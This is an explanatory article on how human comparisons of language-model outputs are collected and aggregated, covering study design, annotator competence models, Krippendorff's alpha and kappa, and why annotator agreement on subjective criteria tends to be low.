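# Aggregating human judgements of language-model outputs when annotators disagree

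## How are human comparisons of model outputs collected?

Most prompts have no single correct reply to check a language model's output against. Two explanations of the same idea can both be accurate while one is much easier to follow. Developers and researchers therefore ask people, known as annotators, to compare outputs. An annotator looks at two outputs for the same prompt and chooses the better one on a stated criterion, such as clarity or overall quality. Many studies also allow ties. Annotators may be crowd workers hired by the task through platforms such as Prolific, screened experts, or ordinary users. ChatGPT, for instance, occasionally shows its users two responses to one query and asks them to click the one they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies this practice as a source of training data.

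A single answer is an unreliable basis for a label. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 of their own comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Different people also disagree for other reasons, including carelessness and taste, so many studies give each comparison to several annotators. Aggregation then combines their votes into one answer, called the inferred label. The simplest method is the majority vote, which counts everyone equally. Chance-corrected agreement instead measures how much more often annotators agree than they would by answering at random. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

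The labels have three main uses, and the most visible is ranking systems. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better reply. The site gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month.

Developers also use labels to train reward models, programs that score outputs to steer a language model's further training towards what people prefer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diverging Preferences* that developers normally reduce the annotators' answers to a majority vote before this step.

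Finally, human labels are used to check automated judges, which are language models that compare outputs in place of people. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes once they set ties aside, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Errors in single labels can cancel out in a ranking, but Jha (2026) notes in *Whose Gold?* that reward-model training and the checking of judges both depend on the labels of individual comparisons.

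### One study from start to finish

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) document nearly every step of collecting human comparisons in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents and a language model then writes an answer from them, with citations. The study's dataset, CrowdRAG-25, starts from 301 search topics used in an earlier research competition. For each topic, hired writers produced three responses of about 250 words: a bulleted list, an essay and a news-style text. GPT-4o wrote three more from the same instructions and sources. Half of the responses are therefore human writing, which let the researchers compare people with the model.

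Judging covered 65 of the topics. Six responses per topic make 15 pairings, nine of which set a human text against a machine text. That gives 975 pairs. For 377 of them the researchers added the same two texts in reversed order, which brought the pool to 1,352. Annotators answered seven questions about each pair:

| Criterion | "Which response…" | Tie allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Topical correctness | better answers the query? | yes |
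| Logical coherence | is easier to follow? | yes |
| Stylistic coherence | has a more consistent writing style? | yes |
| Broad coverage | looks at more aspects of the topic? | yes |
| Deep coverage | explains things more in detail? | yes |
| Internal consistency | is clearer about how different views fit together? | yes |
| Overall quality | is better overall? | no |

If one comparison is one pair judged on one criterion, then 1,352 pairs and seven criteria make 9,464 comparisons. Five annotators judged each comparison, which gives 47,320 judgements.

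Gienapp and colleagues recruited 420 annotators from Prolific. They admitted only people whose first language was English, who lived in a country where English is an official language, and who had completed at least 500 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 99%. Each questionnaire held 15 pairs, drawn at random but balanced by length to keep the workload even. The average worker judged 16 pairs (the range was 11 to 46), making about 112 judgements.

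To catch people who clicked through without reading, the researchers rejected any questionnaire finished in under ten minutes and had other workers redo it. This minimum is lenient, since ten minutes allows 20 seconds for each of the 30 texts, enough for a fast reader to read 120 words, or roughly half of a response. Speed is also an ambiguous signal. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), whose *ResponseRank* method learns the strength of preferences from signals such as response time, observe that quick answers often go with strong preferences and that some people are faster than others. A minimum time for the whole questionnaire still allows quick answers to easy pairs, but it doesn't catch annotators who guess slowly.

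The researchers had five workers judge each comparison to guard against misunderstanding and poor work. Workers were assigned at random, and the majority would be wrong only if at least three of the five made a mistake on the same comparison. The researchers then inferred the labels with MACE, a statistical model that estimates how trustworthy each annotator is and weights the votes accordingly.

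Workers earned $5.50 per questionnaire, or $13.20 an hour at the average completion time of 25 minutes. They spent about 14 seconds on each question, including reading. Gienapp and colleagues report a cost of $0.06 per judgement and $0.30 per inferred label, since each label is based on five judgements. Including pilots, platform fees and tax, this part of the study cost $3,672.54, or about $0.08 per judgement and $0.39 per label across everything they collected.

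GPT-4o was far cheaper, at $44.70 for 10,556 judgements, but its answers matched the human labels little better than chance (alpha between 0.00 and 0.16, depending on the criterion and the prompt). Zheng and colleagues reported 85% for GPT-4, but they measured raw agreement (the share of matching answers) rather than alpha. They also used only votes without ties, and the models they compared ranged from very weak to very strong.

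### Choices that alter the labels

Annotators can also score each output separately instead of comparing two directly, and the preference then follows from the scores. In a pilot by Gienapp and colleagues, five workers rated each of 47 responses on the seven criteria, using four-point scales that ran, for example, from "very basic" to "very detailed". After the researchers removed the weakest annotators, alpha was 0.21 for ratings and 0.41 for comparisons. With all annotators included, alpha for comparisons was 0.19. A plausible reason for the lower agreement on ratings is that people use scales differently. A strict annotator may give a response a 2 and a lenient annotator may give it a 3, although both would prefer it to the same alternative.

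The pilot was small, though, and an alpha for four-point scores of single texts is not quite the same quantity as an alpha for choices between two. Machine translation offers a cleaner test. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each text under three set-ups, and converted all the answers to "better", "worse" or "tie" before calculating alpha:

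| Set-up | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark the errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose the better of two, without marking errors | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Simply choosing between two translations barely improved agreement here, but it took about 60% less time than marking errors one translation at a time. Agreement clearly improved in German when translators saw both translations and also had to mark the errors.

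Ratings can also be reliable. For *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, two independent groups of native speakers used worked examples to rate five responses to each prompt, and alpha was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. The CrowdRAG-25 result is therefore good evidence that comparisons work better than ratings for that task and that kind of worker, but weaker evidence that they work better in general.

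The format can also change which output wins. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both ratings and direct rankings of the same responses and found that the preferences from the two formats contradicted each other in about 60% of cases. Human annotators called two responses equal in 30.9% of direct rankings. Separate ratings produced ties in 40.8% of cases, because any two responses with the same score count as equal.

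If an annotator sees no difference between two outputs and has no tie button, their choice is close to random but is recorded as a preference. If there is a tie button, annotators differ in how readily they press it. Zheng and colleagues asked theirs to use it "sparsely". Raw agreement between their experts was 63% with ties included and 81% without them. Part of that increase is due to chance, because two people answering at random agree a third of the time when there are three options and half the time when there are two.

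In CrowdRAG-25, annotators must choose one response on overall quality but can give a neutral answer to the other six questions, so the agreement figures for overall quality are not strictly comparable with the rest. Three of the researchers also judged 30 especially hard pairs and chose the neutral answer more often than the crowd workers, who tended to avoid it. Some interfaces warn annotators about doubtful ties. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about whether AI assistants leak private information, the interface displays a warning if an annotator selects a tie after marking only one of the two responses as a leak, but the annotator can override it.

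**One overall question or several criteria.** A single overall judgement is quick to collect, but it hides how the annotator weighed one quality against another. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how different errors affect that judgement. One group of crowd workers rated 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A different group marked the same outputs for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the errors. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no weight, but they were too rare (under 1% of outputs) for this result to tell us much.

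In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either assertively or cautiously, hid that instruction from the annotators, and checked 300 examples per error type themselves. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in the assertive texts. Overall quality and perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, though the direction of causation is unclear, since good answers may simply sound more confident. The annotators rated outputs rather than comparing them, and the researchers knew the hypothesis when they did the "expert" check. The finding still matters for comparisons, because an annotator choosing between a confident false answer and a hesitant correct one can make the same mistake.

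Rating criteria separately helps only partly. Hosking and colleagues included responses that belonged to a different prompt. These deserved low marks for relevance, but annotators also marked them down for factual errors, even though there was no reason for them to contain more. A bad impression on one criterion evidently affects ratings on others. This effect was moderate in CrowdRAG-25. The correlation between the inferred labels of any two criteria (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings) ranged from 0.18 to 0.57 and averaged 0.37, so annotators did distinguish between the seven questions. But Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness, the quality that single overall scores most worryingly underweight, because judging it would have required checking each response closely against its sources.

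Automated judges often favor whichever answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Gienapp and colleagues tested whether people also do this, using the 377 pairs that annotators had judged in both orders. If position swayed them, annotators who saw the same order should agree with each other more than those who saw different orders. Average agreement (alpha) was 0.18 for one order, 0.20 for the other and 0.18 for both together. The largest gap on any criterion was 0.04, for stylistic coherence.

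They also compared agreement on the first seven pairs in each questionnaire with agreement on the remaining eight, to look for learning or fatigue, and found 0.19 and 0.20. Order apparently did little harm, but the test is indirect, because a mild lean towards the first response might not show up in levels of agreement. Counting votes for the first position would be a useful addition, and randomizing the order protects the labels whether or not annotators have such a lean.

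### Which datasets allow a competence model?

MACE and related models estimate each annotator's competence, the probability that they report the true label instead of guessing. The models do this without independently known correct labels, using only how each annotator's answers agree with other people's. Several annotators must therefore judge the same comparison. Each annotator also needs a stable identity, which can be a pseudonym, to link their answers across many comparisons, because a single dissenting vote could be an error, a matter of taste or the only correct answer.

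The number of answers per person also matters. Someone who guesses between two options on six comparisons has an 11% chance of matching the majority at least five times and looking like a good annotator. Matching at the same rate by luck on a hundred independent comparisons is practically impossible. *PrivacyAlign* let each annotator submit only one set of six items in order to bring in a wide range of people, so one can learn very little about any one of them. CrowdRAG-25 has about 112 judgements per worker, but they come from only 16 pairs, so they provide less independent evidence than 112 separate comparisons would.

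Here is how the best-known datasets compare:

| Dataset | Annotators | Judgements of the same item | Fit for a competence model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdRAG-25 | 420 crowd workers | 5 | yes |
| MultiPref | 189 crowd workers and experts | 4 | yes |
| MT-Bench | 58 experts, plus the benchmark's authors | about 1.4 on average | barely |
| HelpSteer2 | about 1,000 crowd workers | 3 to 5 | no, identities missing |
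| PRISM | 1,500 participants | 1 | no, nothing shared |

MultiPref, from 2024, comes closest to an ideal test bed. It has 10,461 pairs of outputs from six models, and two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that the annotators came from Prolific, that education was one of the criteria for classing them as experts or ordinary workers, and that each labelled about 225 pairs on average. The dataset's weakness is that each group has only two annotators per pair, so there is no majority within a group when they disagree. Jha found that the two experts on a pair disagreed about half the time. A competence model can break the tie by giving one annotator more weight, but the result then depends on how well the model has estimated the weights.

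MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote to test chat models. Their experts, mostly graduate students, earned $20 for judging 20 questions and voted on which of two answers was better overall. Six models make 15 pairs, so 80 questions with two turns each give 2,400 possible comparisons. Jha counts 3,355 human votes, so many comparisons had one judge or none. Whenever an annotator disagreed with GPT-4, the interface displayed GPT-4's reasoning and offered the annotator a chance to switch, which annotators were willing to do in 34% of these cases. A vote changed in this way would no longer be independent evidence, and a competence model depends on independence between annotators.

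*HelpSteer2* has several ratings for each response but doesn't identify the annotators. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and added two more people when the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. They then kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, dropped annotators who often disagreed with others, and removed about 10% of the samples because disagreement remained. Altogether they excluded roughly half of all annotations. This worked for their purpose, and a reward model trained on the remaining 10,681 pairs took first place on a leading benchmark in June 2024. But the filtering is a serious loss for the study of disagreement, because it removed the cases where annotators disagreed most.

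According to Jha, the dataset as published contains averaged scores without annotator identities. The individual ratings came out later with *Diverging Preferences*, including those for the samples that Wang and colleagues had dropped. Individual ratings show how much people disagreed about a response, but estimating an annotator's competence also requires knowing which ratings came from the same person.

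For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds and values, and gave each a pseudonymous identifier. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on subjects of their own choosing. In the first turn, they rated up to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participants never saw. Since everyone wrote their own prompts, no two people judged the same outputs. That suits research on personal taste, and *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the data to adapt models to individual users. But it also means that researchers can't detect a participant who rated at random by comparing their ratings with someone else's ratings of the same outputs. Chatbot Arena has the same limitation, and its visitors don't register.

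Data with more than one annotator per comparison is still scarce. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed datasets in which at least two annotators had judged every pair. It had to discard most of the data from one of its four sources because a single person had labelled most comparisons, and for another source it used several reward models in place of human annotators.

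*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, the largest recent addition, with 233,319 comparisons collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each annotator took part in many conversations, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses. On that subset, a competence model would have more votes per item than in any dataset in the table. The researchers had found that models sampled in the ordinary way give replies that reflect much the same values, which leaves annotators no differences in values to disagree about. They therefore prompted a model to write four responses that represent diverse values. This was designed to produce a lot of disagreement, much of which is likely to come from people who read carefully and want different things.

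## What does Krippendorff's alpha measure?

Raw agreement goes up when annotators have fewer answers to choose from or when one answer is much more common than the others. Two people who each vote for the same model nine times out of ten, without reading the outputs, will agree on about 82% of comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement expected if their votes had nothing to do with the outputs.

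Klaus Krippendorff developed the measure for content analysis, in which several people sort texts such as newspaper articles into categories and researchers draw conclusions from the results. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives this general formula:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha is therefore 1 when the observed disagreement is zero, and 0 when the two disagreements are equal.

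### Calculating alpha from a table of votes

Suppose three annotators judge four comparisons and choose output A or output B each time:

| Comparison | Votes | Pairs of votes that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A A | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | A A B | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | B B B | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | A B B | 2 of 3 |

Four of the 12 pairs differ, so the observed disagreement is 0.333 and raw agreement is 67%.

The expected disagreement is the chance that two votes drawn at random from all 12 differ. There are six As and six Bs. Whichever is drawn first, six of the remaining 11 votes differ from it, so this chance is 6/11, or 0.545. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.333/0.545 = 0.39, which means the annotators disagreed 61% as often as they would have by chance.

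The divisor is 11 rather than 12 because a vote can't form a pair with itself. This is alpha's correction for small samples. Dividing by 12 would give an expected disagreement of 0.5 and an alpha of 0.33. With thousands of votes, the correction makes no visible difference.

Comparisons often have unequal numbers of votes. If a comparison has m votes, Krippendorff weights each pair by 1/(m − 1), so that the comparison counts in proportion to its votes. Without the weights, a comparison with five votes would count ten times as much as one with two, since five votes form ten pairs. A single vote forms no pair and drops out of both terms. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers supply 41 codes for 12 items, but only 40 count because one item has a single code.

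Many of the votes in MT-Bench would drop out in this way, and alpha can't be calculated for PRISM because its participants shared no items. The individual ratings from HelpSteer2 are enough to calculate alpha, because the formula doesn't use annotators' identities.

### Ties as a middle answer

The example uses alpha for nominal data, meaning categories without an order, so two votes either match or differ. If annotators can also choose a tie, the answers have a natural order (A, tie, B), and a vote for A is arguably closer to a tie than to a vote for B. Alpha can account for this with a distance function, which gives some disagreements more weight than others.

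Krippendorff's interval function squares the difference between the numbers assigned to two answers. If A is 1, a tie is 2 and B is 3, the distance from A to a tie is 1 and the distance from A to B is 4. His ordinal function calculates the distances from the number of votes each answer received. When A and B are equally common, the ratio between these two distances is also one to four.

If the two dissenters in the example had chosen a tie instead of the opposite output, nominal alpha would be 0.51 and ordinal alpha 0.82 for the same 12 votes. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, report a similar gap in a larger example. Five observers rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Nominal alpha was 0.48 and ordinal alpha 0.76, because most disagreements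 were between adjacent ratings. An alpha for data with ties is hard to interpret unless the researchers name the distance function.

Researchers can also set the distances between categories themselves. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) give an example with two opposed categories and one in between. They count a disagreement between the middle category and either of the others as half a disagreement, which raises alpha only from about 0.80 to 0.82. But they warn that such choices make it even harder to say what a good value of alpha is.

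Any ordered version of alpha assumes that a tie means "about equally good". If annotators choose a tie because both outputs are useless, or because they don't know the subject, the tie isn't halfway between A and B, and nominal alpha is the safer choice.

### The same votes, coded by screen side or by model

Now suppose the votes are AAA, AAB, AAA and AAB. Raw agreement is still 67%, but the bag holds ten As and two Bs, so the chance of drawing two different votes falls to 0.303. The observed disagreement of 0.333 is higher than that, so alpha is −0.10.

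When annotators compare two models, this example and the first one can be the same set of votes. Say that model X appears on the left in the first two comparisons and on the right in the other two:

| Comparison | Position of X | Votes coded by model | Votes coded by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | X X X | L L L |
| 2 | left | X X Y | L L R |
| 3 | right | X X X | R R R |
| 4 | right | X X Y | L R R |
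| **Alpha** | | **−0.10** | **0.39** |

The same votes can give a different alpha depending on how researchers code them. If they code votes by side and randomize the sides, left and right each win about half the time, and expected disagreement is close to its maximum. If they code votes by model and model X usually wins, expected disagreement is small, so even a few dissenting votes lower alpha.

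Coding by side tests whether annotators do better than someone clicking at random, who can't favor X because the interface doesn't show which model wrote which text. Coding by model is a harder test, because it compares annotators with someone who votes for X nearly every time, whatever the prompt. Alpha is then high only if annotators also agree on which prompts Y handled better. This is useful when the labels of individual comparisons matter, but it doesn't count agreement that X is better overall, which is what a ranking needs.

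In the extreme case, every annotator prefers model X on every comparison. If the votes are coded by model, observed and expected disagreement are both zero and the formula is undefined, so *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006) sets alpha to 0 by definition. If the same votes are coded by side, alpha is 1.

Coding by model can also mislead. If all annotators see each pair in the same order and click left without reading, their votes split evenly between X and Y across pairs and they never disagree on a pair, so alpha is 1. Coding by side reveals the problem, because every vote is for the left. If annotators see the outputs in different orders, "left" no longer refers to one text, so the researchers need to label the two texts A and B at random and keep those labels the same for everyone.

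With two equally common answers and a large dataset, expected disagreement is 0.5 and the formula becomes:

alpha = 2 × raw agreement − 1

An alpha of 0.5 then means that two annotators agree 75% of the time. The same alpha corresponds to quite different levels of raw agreement when there are more answers or one answer dominates:

| Alpha | Two answers, equally common | Three answers, equally common | Two answers, split 90 to 10 |
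|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 47% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 91% |
| 0.667 | 83% | 78% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 87% | 96% |

Raw agreement among the MT-Bench experts was 63% with ties included and 81% without them. If the possible answers were equally common within each case, these figures would convert to alphas of roughly 0.45 and 0.62.

### Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa

Many papers instead report a coefficient called kappa, which applies the same idea to agreement rather than disagreement. Kappa is observed agreement minus expected agreement, divided by 1 minus expected agreement. Two versions are common.

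Fleiss's kappa works for any number of annotators and estimates chance agreement from the same pooled votes as alpha, but without the small-sample correction. On the first example it is 0.33. It requires the same number of votes for every comparison and does not account for ordered answers, but on a large dataset with nominal answers it is practically identical to alpha.

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and calculates chance agreement from how often each one chooses each label. If one chooses ties far more often than the other, the expected agreement is lower, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a fault because systematic differences between annotators make the data harder to reproduce.

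Artstein and Poesio see some use in Cohen's kappa. They imagine two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. The two will often disagree, but when they agree, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two like-minded analysts. For judging whether other annotators would produce the same labels, Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha or Fleiss's version of kappa. The choice seldom matters much in practice, and in one of their studies, with 18 annotators, the two ways of calculating chance agreement gave nearly identical results. Cohen's kappa is also awkward for crowdsourced labels, since any two workers may have judged few of the same comparisons.

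### Where 0.667 and 0.8 come from

Researchers often call data reliable if alpha is at least 0.8, and good enough for tentative conclusions if it is at least 0.667. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 threshold to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. He observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when the reliability of the coding is below 0.8. For example, a researcher testing whether newspapers' topics were related to their tone would probably miss the connection if the coding was too noisy. He also assumed that the disagreement was random.

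Carletta herself had introduced the thresholds to computational linguistics in 1996, twelve years before this critique. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff's original description of the lower threshold was "highly tentative and cautious", and by 2004 he called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of coding software, cites his 2019 edition for the advice to reject data below 0.667. Medical researchers often follow a more lenient scale from 1977, on which 0.5 counts as "moderate" agreement.

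The thresholds fit human comparisons of model outputs poorly for two reasons. One is that alpha describes the reliability of single votes, whereas an inferred label may combine five votes. In a typical computational linguistics project, as Artstein and Poesio describe it, one person labels each item and researchers measure agreement on a small shared sample. The reliability of single votes matters in that case because each label is a single vote.

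A simple model shows how much more accurate a majority vote can be than a single vote. Assume that every comparison has a true answer, that the two possible answers are equally common, and that each annotator independently knows the true answer with probability θ (their competence) and otherwise guesses at random. Two annotators always agree when both know the answer and agree half the time otherwise, so raw agreement is (1 + θ²)/2 and alpha is θ². If alpha is 0.5, competence is 0.71, and a single vote is right 85% of the time, while a majority of five is right about 98% of the time. Even if alpha is 0.2, a majority of five is right 87% of the time, against 72% for a single vote. These are best cases, because real annotators make some of the same mistakes and some comparisons have no true answer.

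The other reason is that the kind of disagreement affects a machine-learning system as well as the amount. Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate annotators' errors, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. When the errors were random, the network could learn despite them even at very low agreement, and it scored better against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones.

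In a second version, the simulated annotators overused one label. The network learned to overuse it too, and because the test labels had the same flaw, its measured performance was misleadingly good. This could happen even with agreement above 0.8 when the real pattern in the data was weak. A reward model could learn annotators' shared preference for longer answers in the same way, so it is worth checking whether dissenting votes tend to go to the longer output, whatever alpha is.

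### Objections to correcting for chance

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described a paradox in which raw agreement is high but chance-corrected agreement is low. Artstein and Poesio illustrate it with data in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two people who answer at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so raw agreement of 90% is worse than chance, even though most of the labels are correct. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) examined Cohen's kappa at different degrees of skew and found the effect noticeable once the more common category exceeds about 60%. Many comparisons between a stronger and a weaker model would exceed that level if researchers coded each vote by the model it favoured.

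The main argument against raw agreement is that it can't distinguish careful annotators from indiscriminate ones. University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* has an invented example in which one observer answers "yes" in 20 of 100 cases. A second observer also says "yes" 20 times, and a third always says "no". Both agree with the first observer 80% of the time, but alpha is 0.38 for the first and second observers and −0.11 for the first and third.

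Artstein and Poesio also show that when one answer is rare, the corrected figure is approximately the chance that, if one annotator gives that answer, another does too. In the skewed example, the other two annotators disagreed with each vote for Y, which is why alpha was slightly negative.

*Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports growing complaints about alpha and Cohen's kappa since 2013. Gwet (2008) proposed an alternative called AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Skew hardly affected AC1 in the tests reported in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. But a coefficient that stays high when nearly all votes go to X gives less warning of annotators who vote for X out of habit. With two outputs and no ties, a simpler way to remove the skew is to randomize which side each output appears on and code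 votes by side. This doesn't help if most votes are ties.

Another objection is that annotators can agree on a wrong answer. If all three prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant correct one, their agreement is perfect. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) list this among the shortcomings of chance-corrected coefficients in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, along with the failure to correct for individual biases. An annotator who chooses ties too readily lowers alpha, even if the habit is regular enough to correct for. Paun and colleagues favor statistical models of annotators, such as MACE.

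Artstein and Poesio accept that annotators can share a mistake, just as two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. They see agreement as necessary for trusting labels, but not as proof that the labels are correct. Replacing alpha with a model of annotators doesn't fully solve this problem, because a model that uses only the votes can't detect a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

### Attaching a confidence interval

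Another sample of comparisons would give a somewhat different alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing data. Krippendorff describes a version that keeps the expected disagreement fixed because it is fairly stable. A program lists every pair of votes on the same item, draws the same number of pairs at random with repeats allowed, and recalculates alpha. After 10,000 or 20,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The method fails when alpha is 1, because there are no disagreements to draw.

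For the 40 newspaper articles, ordinal alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Based on the same draws, the estimated probability that the true value was below 0.8 was 95%, and the probability that it was below 0.7 was 1%. These probabilities are more informative than a test of whether alpha is above zero, because annotators can easily agree more often than chance and still be unreliable.

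Drawing pairs separately treats them as independent, but pairs from the same comparison can share votes. In AAB, for example, each vote belongs to two of the three pairs. Drawing whole comparisons, with all their votes, avoids this problem. If annotators answered several questions about the same outputs, as in CrowdRAG-25, it is better to draw whole prompts.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty about alpha. If two annotators judge 100 comparisons, with two equally common answers, and agree on 75, alpha is about 0.5 and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.67. With 1,000 comparisons at the same rate of agreement, the interval narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55.

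## Why is agreement often 0.5 or lower on subjective criteria?

People who compare language-model outputs seldom reach an alpha of 0.667, let alone 0.8. Some annotators guess or lack the skill, some outputs are too similar to tell apart, some questions are vague, and people want different things from the same answer. Alpha combines disagreement from all these causes into one number, so the same value can occur when nearly all the labels are correct or when they don't reflect what a minority wants.

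### Measured agreement

In CrowdRAG-25, ordinal alpha averaged 0.19 across the seven criteria before filtering. Gienapp and colleagues found the most agreement on broad coverage and deep coverage (0.28 each) and the least on consistency of writing style (0.11). Agreement on overall quality was 0.17.

Trained experts do better, even with much longer texts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of AI-written research reports, each judged by three experts from a group of 16. Fleiss's kappa was 0.428 and raw agreement was 71.4%. All the experts had at least a master's degree. Before starting, they had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, and the guidelines recommended spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair.

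*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.478 between human judges on MT-Bench and an accuracy of 82.7%, but the two figures measure different things. The alpha is ordinal and covers three answers (one model, the other model or a tie). The accuracy is the share of votes that match the majority vote on the same item, and each vote counts towards that majority. The figures seem to conflict if the accuracy is read as raw agreement on two equally common answers, since 82.7% would then imply an alpha of 0.65.

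This inflates accuracy considerably, because 599 of the 761 items have only two votes. If the two votes differ, there is no majority, and Haldar and Hockenmaier don't explain how they chose a label. If they picked either answer, one of the votes still counted as correct. An accuracy of 82.7% would then correspond to raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 63% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included. With three equally common answers, 65% agreement gives a nominal alpha of about 0.48, so the two figures are compatible.

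In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) had 468 crowd workers score 900 responses one at a time, deducting points for listed faults. About five workers scored each response. Alpha between each worker and the average of the others was 0.32. An average is less noisy than a single score, so alpha between two individual workers would be lower, nearer 0.2 if their errors are independent.

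Agreement is lowest for fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories on five literary qualities and overall preference. Alpha averaged 0.07, and raw agreement was 54%, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

The table adds two figures from Zhang and colleagues, who used a version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to larger disagreements:

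| Study | Items | Judges per item | Coefficient | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | MT-Bench conversations, in pairs | 2 to 5 | ordinal alpha | 0.48 |
| Lv and colleagues | research reports, in pairs | 3 experts | Fleiss's kappa | 0.43 |
| Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 scores, converted to preferences | 3 to 5 crowd workers | weighted kappa | 0.39 |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | single responses | about 5 crowd workers | alpha, one against the average of the others | 0.32 |
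| Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref outputs, in pairs | 4 crowd workers and experts | weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| Gienapp and colleagues | answers to search topics, in pairs | 5 crowd workers | ordinal alpha | 0.19 |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth* | short stories, in pairs | 7 students | alpha | 0.07 |

The coefficients differ too much for the order of the rows to mean a lot, but every value is below 0.5.

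### Careless or unskilled annotators

Random guessing alone could produce such figures only if many annotators guessed. If two answers are equally common, a share g of annotators guess at random, and everyone else agrees perfectly, then alpha is (1 − g)², because two annotators agree more often than chance only when neither is guessing. An alpha of 0.5 would require 29% of annotators to guess, and an alpha of 0.19 would require 56%.

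Carelessness is common, but probably not common enough to explain agreement this low. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements (16%) because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. In CrowdRAG-25, removing roughly the weakest quarter of workers raised average alpha to only 0.41, even though a filter that favors people who agree with others is bound to raise agreement. Sturgeon and colleagues used attention checks and still found agreement of 0.32.

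*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of how well models' responses suit Arab culture, examines the 50 responses whose ratings differed most. The researchers attributed only a few of these disputes to annotator error, meaning that a rating contradicted the annotator's own written reason. These 50 responses aren't a random sample, though, and wouldn't include careless ratings that were only slightly off.

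Skimming also seems to explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read responses before choosing between them. They tended to skip the end of a response, especially one they later rejected, but reading less was not associated with more disagreement.

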